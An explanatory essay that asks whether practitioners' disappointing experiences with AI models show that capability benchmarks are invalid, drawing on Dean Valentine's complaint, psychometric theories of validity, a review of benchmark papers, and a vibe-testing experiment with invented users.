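# Do practitioners' impressions undermine the validity of AI capability benchmarks?

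## The argument from experience against benchmark scores

Researchers compare AI models using capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies publish benchmark scores with almost every model they release. People who use these models in their work often find them better or worse than they expected from the scores, and some blame the benchmarks.

Dean Valentine, a co-founder of the computer-security start-up ZeroPath, made a widely shared version of this complaint in *On Recent AI Model Progress* (2025). He claimed that new models kept scoring higher on public tests while hardly improving at the work he needed from them. He first published the post on ZeroPath's blog, and it spread when he put it on the discussion forum LessWrong under the title "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit", as Romero recounts in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress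 Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (2025).

### Benchmarks, scores and leaderboards

SWE-bench, whose rising scores Valentine contrasted with his own experience, shows how such a test works. Each task comes from the history of a real open-source software project. The model receives the project's code as it stood on a past date and a bug report from that time, such as a report that a function crashes when given an empty list. It must change the code to fix the bug. A grader, the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, then runs small test programs, some of which the project's developers wrote when they fixed the bug. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test. A model that fixes 300 of 500 bugs scores 60%.

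Other benchmarks use exam questions with one right answer, games, or office work that an expert or another model marks. Each benchmark gives every model the same tasks and marks them the same way, so no model scores higher because it got easier questions.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on a single benchmark, by an index that combines several scores, or by the votes of users who compare answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a well-known index. According to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index in mid-November 2026 with 65 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Readers may naturally read such a list as a ranking by general capability, meaning how able each model is across all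 intellectual work, including work that none of the tests contains.

Companies encourage that reading. On the launch page for an earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. In the next sentence, it credited the model with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work. The remark about judgment is a claim about what customers will find when they use the model, and Valentine thought claims of that sort no longer matched the scores.

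### What Valentine reported

Valentine and three friends started their company in June 2024. They wanted to build a tool that could search large codebases for security holes without supervision and do much of the work of penetration testers, who are paid to attack a system with its owner's permission. Within three months, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company moved parts of its service from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the new model, and its scores on an internal benchmark immediately began to approach the maximum. Valentine also noticed that the new model described vulnerabilities and estimated their severity better, as if it could better infer the intent behind incomplete instructions.

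After that, the company tried nearly every major release that came with a claim of improvement. The next version of Sonnet, which users nicknamed Claude 3.6, brought a minor gain, and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. No other model, including OpenAI's new models that reason at length before answering, made a significant difference to the internal benchmark results or the developers' ability to find new bugs. ZeroPath's scanner improved a lot over those months, but Valentine attributed this to ordinary engineering.

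Valentine was nervous about publishing, since the fault might have been in his own company's design. Then he talked to other founders from Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, who were working on different problems in different industries. Most of them had also found that new models had good benchmark scores but were mediocre at the founders' own work. Valentine concluded that the gains the laboratories were announcing "are not reflective of economic usefulness or generality".

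The evidence for this argument is of two kinds. The first is practitioners' impressions, the judgements of a model's ability that people form by using it for their own work, without a fixed scoring rule. The founders' anecdotes belong here. The second is ZeroPath's internal benchmark, which was private and closer to the job. To that extent, Valentine was setting one test against another, which is much less radical than setting experience against testing. He wanted his own test because the public security tests of the time, he wrote, consisted either of questions about isolated blocks of code or of tasks on a web application of under a thousand lines. Neither required what he considered the hard parts of the work: navigating a code base too large for the model to take in at once, inferring what the application is supposed to protect, and understanding it well enough to see where the protection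 fails.

Valentine gave no scores from the internal benchmark and did not describe its tasks, so an outsider cannot tell how small the minor gain was. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored near the maximum, its successors could not have scored much higher. The developers' success at finding new bugs has no such limit, so it is better evidence than the benchmark result, though Valentine gave no figures for it either.

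Romero thought the post deserved extra attention because a Y Combinator founder is hardly a sceptic about AI. That is a fair point, but Valentine also said that slow progress was good for him, because he could sell a product built on the models only while they could not do the whole job themselves.

Valentine considered three explanations. The laboratories might be cheating by training models on the test answers, which he guessed was true "in part but not in whole". The test scores might not reflect usefulness, because the tests consist of short, self-contained puzzles, unlike most jobs. Or the models might be capable but fail to do what the user wants. When his company told them to report only flaws that affected a live system, they kept flagging merely possible ones, which he attributed to training that rewards sounding smart in conversation.

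### Who the practitioners are

In this dispute, a practitioner is someone who uses AI models daily for professional work, such as a software developer, a scientist, an analyst, or a founder like Valentine. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 such people. Nearly half were experts in AI or machine learning, nearly all the rest had some other technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. Most (82%) had done some vibe-testing, which means informally trying a model on their own prompts and judging the answers by their own criteria. 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores would suggest. The respondents were volunteers who answered posts on X and Reddit, and people with strong views about testing models were presumably the most likely to respond. The survey therefore shows that the experience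 is familiar among keen technical users, but not how common it is among everybody else.

Practitioners complain about public benchmarks, and many make their decisions without them. In the interviews for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), none of the people who build products on language models reported using a large suite such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, to evaluate a product in use. One said the team's evaluation was ultimately "based on vibes". Some people with inside knowledge of the tests distrust them too. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* of his "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks".

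The dispute has continued even as models have become much better. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, and 极客公园 reported that result alongside the reactions of well-known users. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after its release. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable and strange. Some days later, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed both the tests and the users' reactions in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and described the feedback as mostly negative. He wrote that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, and he did not conclude that the scores were wrong.

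### The argument in premises

The argument from reports like these to a verdict on benchmarks has more steps than it seems to. They are as follows.

1. Practitioners' impressions are accurate evidence of what a model can do.
2. The impression and the score concern the same ability.
3. The impression and the score concern the same model under the same conditions.
4. When the impression and the score conflict, the score is the one in error.

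Therefore the benchmark is not a valid measure of the ability, and leaderboards built on such benchmarks do not measure general capability.

Valentine did not state the argument in this form, and he would not have accepted all of it, since his third explanation allows that the models may well have the ability their scores indicate. He came close to the fourth premise when he wrote that his forecasts of AI progress would depend most on his own experience in Cursor, a programming tool with built-in AI models, and on how models handle long tasks like those given to an employee.

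An everyday example helps to separate the premises. Someone enters a room and feels cold, but the thermometer on the wall shows 22 degrees. The thermometer may be broken. But the person may instead have a fever, which would make the feeling poor evidence. They may be feeling a draught, while the thermometer measures only the air's temperature. Or they may be standing by the window while the thermometer hangs over a radiator. They would have to rule out the other three explanations before concluding from feeling cold that the thermometer is wrong.

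Each of these has a counterpart in AI models. Valentine wanted a model to discover unknown security holes in large code bases, whereas SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs that somebody has already reported. The second premise holds only if these abilities are the same or at least rise and fall together. The third fails if the company tested the model with more computing time than the customer gets, or with a different harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. For example, by Mowshowitz's account, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index only at maximum effort, where it scored 65. One setting lower, it tied with Astra at 62, so somebody who runs Fable at that setting has not used the configuration that led the index.

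The fourth premise would follow from the other three if practitioners' impressions were always right, because a score that measured the same thing and disagreed with them would have to be wrong. But hardly anybody thinks that impressions are always right. The first premise is believable only in a weaker form, that practitioners are usually right, or right often enough to count. Then either the impression or the score could be wrong when they conflict, and we need a separate reason to reject the score.

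The conclusion also contains two claims, one about individual benchmarks and one about leaderboards, and the second does not follow from the first. Suppose experience has shown that one benchmark is a bad measure of programming ability. A leaderboard may combine ten benchmarks, and an error in one of them might barely change the total. To reject the leaderboard, one must also show that the other nine share the fault, or that the faulty one has enough weight to change the ranking. Even ten sound benchmarks would not make a sound measure of general capability if they all tested mathematics and code. The argument hardly applies to leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, because these already rely on something close to practitioners' impressions. A person who accepts the first premise has some reason to favor them.

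The premises allow impressions to conflict with scores in either direction. Valentine was disappointed, and so were most of Astra's users, but people can also rate a model above its scores. (Itzhak and colleagues asked their respondents only whether a model had felt different, not whether it had felt better or worse.) Thane Ruthenis, writing on LessWrong in *A Bear Case* (2025), argued that a more appealing personality is enough to make a model seem more intelligent. His example was an update to GPT-4o, after which people reported that it "feels much smarter", though as far as he could tell OpenAI had only made it more pleasant to talk to. He said he had had the same experience with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Its summaries first struck him as dense and intelligent, but the content of most of them turned out to be poor.

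Ruthenis offered this as a guess and did not compare it with any scores. Still, the four premises apply to his case exactly as they do to Valentine's. If impressions are accurate and always override scores when the two conflict, then a benchmark underrates any model that delights its users while its scores stay flat. Anyone who trusts practitioners over the benchmark when a model disappoints them must also trust them when it pleases them, or explain why disappointment is more reliable.

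## What makes a capability benchmark valid

The argument from experience concludes that a benchmark is not a valid measure, so the argument's strength depends on what "valid" means. Psychologists worked on this question long before anyone tested a language model. They cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer them from what people do in tests. The teachers and doctors who know those people sometimes disagree with the results. AI researchers have borrowed most of their terms for discussing validity from psychology.

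A construct is an ability, such as programming, that a test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. Reliability is only the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Suppose a model fixes 401 of a benchmark's 500 bugs on Monday and 399 on Tuesday. The scores, 80.2% and 79.8%, are almost identical, so the benchmark is reliable for this model. But the model may have seen the original fixes during training and reproduced them from memory. Because it would have remembered them on both days, the similar scores cannot rule this out.

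Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on a single scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait with methods that are as similar as possible, while validity is shown by agreement between attempts whose methods are as different as possible. Running the same benchmark twice checks reliability. Comparing its ranking of models with engineers' ranking, based on reviews of code the models wrote for new projects, comes much closer to checking validity, because memorized fixes would not help the models on those projects.

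### Criteria and constructs

The simplest way to check a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an outcome outside the test, such as whether a team accepts the model's work. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the example of an employer who tests how well workers handle blocks because the scores may predict something he cares about, even though he doesn't care about the skill itself. If the criterion is measured later, as job performance is, a correlation between it and the test scores is evidence of predictive validity. If both are measured at about the same time, the correlation is evidence of concurrent validity.

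A test has content validity if its tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the tester wants to know about. This does not depend on how scores relate to any outcome outside the test. A spelling test of words picked at random from a dictionary has good content validity for spelling that dictionary's words. A benchmark of five hundred bugs to fix, all from a handful of projects in one programming language, is not a fair sample of programming tasks.

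For many psychological traits neither approach is enough, since no single outcome or list of tasks captures what people mean by, say, anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by its place in a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A network for programming ability might include the predictions that models with more of it fix more bugs in unfamiliar projects, that they notice more mistakes when reviewing other people's code, and that rewording a bug report hardly affects them. Researchers can test each prediction, and the more varied the predictions that come true, the better the evidence that a benchmark measures programming ability.

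When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. The same three explanations are possible when a programmer finds a high-scoring model useless.

### What goes into a score

A simple equation shows how a score can be reliable and still mislead:

score = loading × ability + test-specific part + error

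The scores of many models on one benchmark can be rescaled so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 1. Ability is the construct, expressed on the same scale. The loading is how strongly ability and score are linked. If it is 0.7, a model whose ability is one standard deviation above average will tend to score 0.7 standard deviations above average. The test-specific part is everything else that consistently raises or lowers a model's score on this test, such as practice with its answer format or memory of its questions. Error is whatever changes from one run to the next. For instance, language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fix a bug in one run and miss it in another.

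If the three parts vary independently, the variance of the score, which is 1, is the sum of their variances. Ability contributes the square of the loading, so a loading of 0.7 gives 49%. If error contributes 5%, the test-specific part contributes the remaining 46%. When the same models take the test again, only the error changes, so the reliability is 0.95. That is excellent, but ability accounts for less than half of the variance in the models' scores.

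Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, used the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in test scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. It can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a science exam because its questions are long, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. He called the opposite fault construct underrepresentation, in which a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability.

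Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which may be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, working out what a vague bug report means is a distraction when measuring pure coding skill but relevant when hiring a programmer. Valentine suggested that the models were capable but failed to do what the user wanted, and whether that is right depends on which of these constructs he had in mind.

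Separating ability from the test-specific part of a score requires more than one test. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing the correlations. Tests of the same trait should correlate highly even when their methods differ (convergent evidence), and more highly than tests of different traits that share a method (discriminant evidence). In the equation, the correlation between two tests that have only the ability in common is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.7 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.56. Two multiple-choice tests might correlate more highly than that just because some models are good at multiple-choice questions.

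Real data often fail this check badly. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with the word test's measure of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected something like a general opinion of each classmate.

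Correlations can also set rough limits on how much of a test's reliable variance reflects its construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test of creativity, which they defined as independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate at .40 with scores in arithmetic, at least 16% of the reliable variance (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If they correlate at .60 with success at laboratory puzzles that require some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the creative share is 36%. The creative share is then between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test valid or invalid. Researchers can make similar estimates for AI benchmarks with factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that could explain the correlations among many tests.

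### From 80% of the tasks to an engineer's job

Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, and somebody concludes that it can do a software engineer's job. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treated every interpretation of a score as an argument in which a series of inferences leads from the score to the conclusion. Each inference rests on assumptions that may be false. Validating the interpretation means showing that the whole argument is plausible, and the weakest assumptions need evidence most. Kane thought that without this argument to guide them, test makers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

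For model M, the argument has at least five inferences.

| Inference | What could break it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| When the grader reports a pass, M has really fixed the bug | Test programs that miss bad fixes or reject good ones | Engineers' own reading of a sample of passes and failures |
| M would score about 80% again | Luck in this run or in the choice of tasks | Repeated runs and a margin of error |
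| M would do about as well on reported bugs in other projects | Unusually easy projects, or fixes M has memorized | A representative sample of projects, and bugs newer than M's training data |
| M is good at programming as a whole | Bug-fixing may be only loosely related to design or code review | High correlations with other kinds of programming test, and lower ones with unrelated tests |
| M can do a software engineer's job | Parts of the job that are not programming, such as finding out what a customer needs | Results at work, such as changes that a team accepts and keeps |

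The first inference is enough to claim that M solved 80% of these tasks, but claiming that we can expect it to solve about 80% of similar tasks also requires the second, which is partly arithmetic. If we treat the 500 tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of an 80% score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. M's success rate on all such tasks is then probably between 76.5% and 83.5%. Another model that scored 82% on a separate sample of the same size would not be clearly better, though comparing two models on each of the same 500 tasks can detect smaller differences.

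Now suppose a company gives M the job. M fixes four out of five bugs that a colleague has already described clearly, as we would expect from its score. But many of the requests it receives are vague, and it often builds something nobody wanted. If the disappointed manager calls the benchmark invalid, we have to ask which interpretation of the score is invalid. The score was sound evidence that M could fix clearly described bugs, but it was poor evidence that M could do the whole job, so it was a mistake to hire M because of it.

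Cronbach and Meehl made this point when they called it "naive", in one sense, to ask whether a test is valid, since some inferences people draw from it may be valid and others not. Messick argued more strongly that validity is a property of the meaning people give to the scores, not of the test itself, because the scores depend on who takes the test and in what circumstances, as well as on the questions. He also counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity, so on his view the company's decision to hire M would need its own justification.

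*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turned these ideas into a procedure for AI. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the testers measured. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, the claim that it can also solve textbook exercises in linear algebra needs only a little more evidence, while the claim that it reasons like an expert mathematician needs much more.

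They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. If it is about the criterion the benchmark measures, the main questions are whether the tasks cover that criterion properly and whether the result holds in other settings. If it is about a different criterion, the claim also needs evidence that the scores predict that criterion, or an argument that connects the two through a shared construct. A claim about a construct such as reasoning needs the most evidence, including convergent and discriminant evidence.

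They applied this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, using only the evidence in the benchmark's own paper. The claim that a high-scoring system can answer questions of that type had reasonable support, since experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts. The claim that such a system has general reasoning ability lacked that support, because nobody had shown that GPQA scores correlated with other measures of reasoning, or that they reflected reasoning rather than memorized facts.

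The claim about M and the engineer's job can be of either type. It may mean that a team would accept M's work as often as an engineer's. Acceptance is then the criterion, and the company could count how often the team accepts each one's work. It could also rely on the benchmark if someone had shown that higher scores go with more accepted work. Neither method requires a theory of programming ability. But the claim may instead mean that M has the general ability of a good engineer and would therefore cope with work nobody has yet given it. Counting accepted changes in one team is not enough to support that claim.

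### Validity as a property of the test

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected much of this tradition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Its validity does not depend on whether anyone has good evidence of this or draws sensible conclusions from the reading.

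Their account is attractive partly because it explains why correlation is not enough for validity. Models trained with more computing power usually program better, so a list of training budgets would correlate with programming ability. But the budget does not measure that ability, because changes in a model's ability do not change what the company has already spent on it. A theory that equates validity with correlation has trouble explaining why such a list is not a valid test of programming ability.

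The disagreement with Messick matters less for model M than it may seem, because Borsboom and colleagues also require us to name an attribute. The benchmark may be valid for measuring skill at fixing reported bugs but invalid for measuring the ability to do an engineer's job, so on either theory "the benchmark is invalid" is incomplete until we say what it is meant to measure. Borsboom and colleagues' first condition also requires that the attribute exist. If "the ability to do an engineer's job" is only a label for a dozen unrelated skills, there is no single attribute for a test to measure. An average over tests of those skills might still be useful, as a cost-of-living index is, without measuring one thing.

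### What benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how much of this evidence the makers of language-model benchmarks provide. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

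About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, because rival definitions exist or no clear one does. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Researchers who disagree on what "reasoning" is can look at the same score and reach opposite conclusions about whether a model can reason.

Benchmark developers often chose tasks for convenience. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of their tasks from them. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

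Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. In the rest, readers cannot tell from the paper's analysis whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Practitioners would most want to see that last comparison, because it helps show whether a high-scoring model will help them at work.

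These figures describe what papers report. A paper may present a good benchmark without a statistical test, or a bad one despite discussing validity at length. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, averaging .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review covered conference papers, so it may have missed tests that companies released without peer review, some of which appear prominently in their announcements.

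Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure, and keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score. They should choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any data they reuse, and check whether models have already seen the questions. They should also report uncertainty, analyze models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what they intended to measure.

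As an example, they examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They judged it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school math questions, although models had probably seen some of the material in training. They were less satisfied with reading the scores as a measure of logical reasoning. As with model M, the narrow claim is much safer than the broad one.

AI researchers are not unusual in neglecting to quantify construct validity. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to do so, and that the validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

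### Where practitioners' impressions fit

A programmer who reads a benchmark and says it looks nothing like real work is judging its face validity, the extent to which a test looks right to the people who use it. This is the weakest kind of evidence, because how a test looks may have nothing to do with what causes its scores. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, the expansion of a column of mercury does not look like a measure of heat. Messick warned that realistic tests can also mislead, because rich simulations of real tasks contain clues that people may use to succeed without the ability being tested.

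A programmer's report that a high-scoring model failed at their work is better evidence. Success at work is a criterion, so if many high-scoring models fail there, the inference from benchmark score to job performance is doubtful. But the report is only the programmer's estimate of how well the model did. Like any other measurement, it has a loading, a specific part and an error. The programmer may rate a model too high because its tone is charming, or too low because of a single memorable failure. Messick said that the principles of validity apply to judgements and ratings as much as to tests.

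Cronbach and Meehl gave an example of a criterion that was no better than the test. Suppose psychologists want to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain drawing are compulsively rigid, and use a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a blotter on the desk. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it would be arbitrary to assume that the psychiatrist is right whenever the ratings and the test disagree.

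A test can replace the judgements that first gave people a reason to trust it. Psychologists originally valued Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of the child's stupidity, psychologists would keep the score unless someone had made a mistake in the testing, and would look for whatever was holding the child back or misleading the teachers. Similarly, people first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and now trust thermometers more than touch.

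Benchmarks have not yet earned the kind of trust that would justify treating disappointed programmers like those three teachers. Thermometers took a long time to earn it. Different observers got the same readings, samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same temperature, and physicists eventually had a theory that explained why mercury expands when heated. Benchmarks share the first advantage, since anyone who uses the same model, tasks and settings should get about the same score. But they have little that resembles the theory, and many of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence of validity.

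A conflict between impressions and scores also shows different things under different theories of validity. On Messick's account, validity is a judgement about how well all the evidence supports an interpretation of the scores, and practitioners' reports are part of that evidence. If careful users keep finding that a high-scoring model fails at their work, the interpretation that the model will be useful to people like them becomes less valid. How much less depends on how accurate their impressions are. The narrower interpretation, that the model can solve tasks like those in the benchmark, may be unaffected.

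Under Borsboom and colleagues' account, a coding benchmark is valid if programming ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores, even if every programmer is disappointed with the models. Their disappointment is at most a reason to suspect that something else is causing the scores. Borsboom and colleagues argue that researchers should study how an attribute affects test scores, not how it relates to other attributes. For a coding benchmark, researchers could read a model's working to see whether it found the bug or recalled the fix, or alter the bugs so that a memorized fix no longer works.

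The same reasoning limits what agreement among practitioners can prove. If every practitioner accepted a leaderboard's ranking of models by general capability, Messick would count that as some evidence for interpreting the ranking that way. Borsboom and colleagues would still consider the leaderboard a valid measure only if a single general capability exists and differences in it produce the differences in scores.

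## What practitioners judge when they try a model

The argument from experience works only if a practitioner's impression and a benchmark score concern the same ability. Coding benchmark developers decide in advance what counts as a pass, but people who try a model on their own work seldom do. Most care whether the answer is right, but also about its tone, length and price, and how easily they can use it in their work. A remark that a model "feels worse" may be about any of these.

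### How people vibe-test

Itzhak and colleagues also asked the mostly technical users in their survey which aspects of an answer matter most to them, allowing more than one choice. Of the respondents, 92% chose correctness, 59% chose clarity and structure, 41% chose fit with their own workflow, and a third chose tone or style. Nearly all of them therefore value correctness, which coding benchmarks measure, and a majority also value something else.

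When asked what benchmarks fail to measure, respondents most often chose fit with their workflow (61%) and style, tone or personality (41%). That may help explain why 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores. But they still saw some value in the scores. When they rated how closely their impressions match published results on a scale from 1 to 7, half answered 5 or 6 and fewer than a quarter answered below 4. The 86% does not show that disagreement is the normal case, because someone can find that scores and impressions usually agree and still remember one striking exception.

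The practitioners mostly improvised their tests. About three quarters tried tasks from their own work, and 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model would interpret them. Only 10% used a consistent set of prompts. Someone who tried two models a month apart may well have given them different tasks.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete task and contain a qualitative judgement. In one, from the technology site Tom's Guide, the tester asked for a concept to be explained to a non-technical reader through cooking, and praised the answers for qualities such as being intuitive or methodical. A tester could still prefer one of two equally accurate answers to that request. The researchers chose the comparisons for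 variety, so the collection shows what kinds of things people judge but not how common each is.

The definition of vibe-testing drawn from the survey and the collection has two parts. People who vibe-test adapt what they test, for example the kind of task, how much background they supply and how much they leave unsaid. They also adapt how they judge, by giving more or less weight to correctness, clarity, tone, mental effort, fit with their workflow and other qualities. A benchmark fixes both for everyone. An impression can therefore differ from a score because the user set a different task or judged the same answer differently.

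Vibe-testing can be careful and systematic. The product builder in *Results-Actionability Gap* whose evaluation was ultimately "based on vibes" kept a "gigantic spreadsheet" for the creative writing assistant she was making. She ran similar prompts for different characters, asked herself whether each line would sound like that character if spoken aloud, and gave marks out of ten. Another participant wrote down what he liked and disliked in a model's output until he had a list of explicit criteria. But a mark for whether a fictional character sounds real is hardly evidence about a coding score.

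### An experiment with four invented users

Itzhak and colleagues built an automatic version of vibe-testing to see how much the user matters, starting with four invented users. The beginner is an undergraduate with limited Python experience who wants very clear, well-explained code, while the advanced developer wants efficient solutions with minimal guidance. Each profile also includes weights from 1 to 5 for several qualities of an answer. The beginner's weights are 5 for clarity and 2 for fit with their workflow, while the advanced developer's are 3 and 5.

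Next, GPT-5.1 rewrote 100 short programming problems for each user. One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. In the beginner's version, the user says they are learning Python for a statistics course and asks for a plain function, an explanation before each block of code and a few small experiments to try. In the advanced developer's version, the user asks only for the final code and a very brief note on the idea and its efficiency. As a control, the researchers produced neutral rewrites, which change the wording without revealing anything about the user, such as by adding "Perform the following task:".

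Two models then answered every version. Test programs checked the code, and other language models compared the two answers from the user's point of view, one quality at a time. These judges compared each pair in both orders, because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first. If only one model's code passed the tests, that model won. Otherwise the judges' verdicts, weighted by the user's profile, decided the winner.

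The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

| User | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Personalized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Just rewording the prompt hardly changed the result, but adding the beginner's wishes reversed it. The researchers' reading of the answers suggests this happened because GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor. If a beginner didn't ask for explanations, only GPT-OSS-20B gave them. When the prompt asked for them, GPT-5.1 gave them too, and the judges usually preferred its answers.

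Correctness had little effect on these preferences. When Itzhak and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie whenever both models had solved the problem, about 94% of the comparisons on the original prompts became ties. On the personalized prompts, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner fell from 77% to 10%, so most of its wins had come from choices between two correct answers.

The first column matters most for the argument from experience. On the same problems, GPT-5.1 almost always lost to GPT-OSS-20B when the judges took the beginner's point of view and almost always won when they took the advanced developer's. If these were two real people, one would report that GPT-5.1 is clearly worse and the other that it is clearly better, while a benchmark would show hardly any difference. All three could be right, just as a first-year student and a professor may prefer different textbooks even if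 neither book contains an error. The student and the professor would contradict each other only if both meant "better for everyone", or if one of them also claimed that the other's book gets the subject wrong.

The beginner's change of mind shows that their low opinion of GPT-5.1 on the original prompts was about how it answers by default. It would have been a mistake to infer from that opinion that the model cannot explain code.

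The judges knew that the beginner wanted explanations, so it is no surprise that they preferred the answers that explained more. The experiment shows that models' habits can differ enough to decide comparisons that a benchmark scores as draws, but not how many real beginners have these preferences. Results for profiles based on two real people's public posts shifted in the same direction, but on only 25 problems. The experiment also covered only coding, with a single prompt and a single answer, whereas a real beginner who got a terse reply could ask for more.

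The 77% is also less reliable than the contrast between the two users, because GPT-5.1 wrote the personalized prompts, competed in the comparison and was one of the three judges. When Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose only from 4% to 40%, so it still lost more often than it won. The contrast between the users changed little when the only judge was Qwen3-14B, which was not a competitor. GPT-5.1 then won 7% of comparisons on the original prompts for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer.

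Human checks gave similar results. Six graduate students compared answers as the model judges had, but for different pairs of models. On the original prompts, they agreed with the model judges about 89% of the time. On the personalized prompts, they agreed with the model judges only 50% of the time and with one another 40% of the time. There were only eight of these comparisons, and some students admitted to skimming the longest answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this result inconclusive, which seems right, but the model judges' verdicts on personalized prompts still lack human support.

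### What people do with the scores

Although people judge much besides correctness when they try a model, all 19 people interviewed by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) for *More than Marketing?* used benchmarks to compare models. The interviewees were in the United States and worked in research, product development or policy. A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it adopted. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A software developer, however, had seen people make minor changes to their code because of a benchmark, but had never seen them base a launch decision on one.

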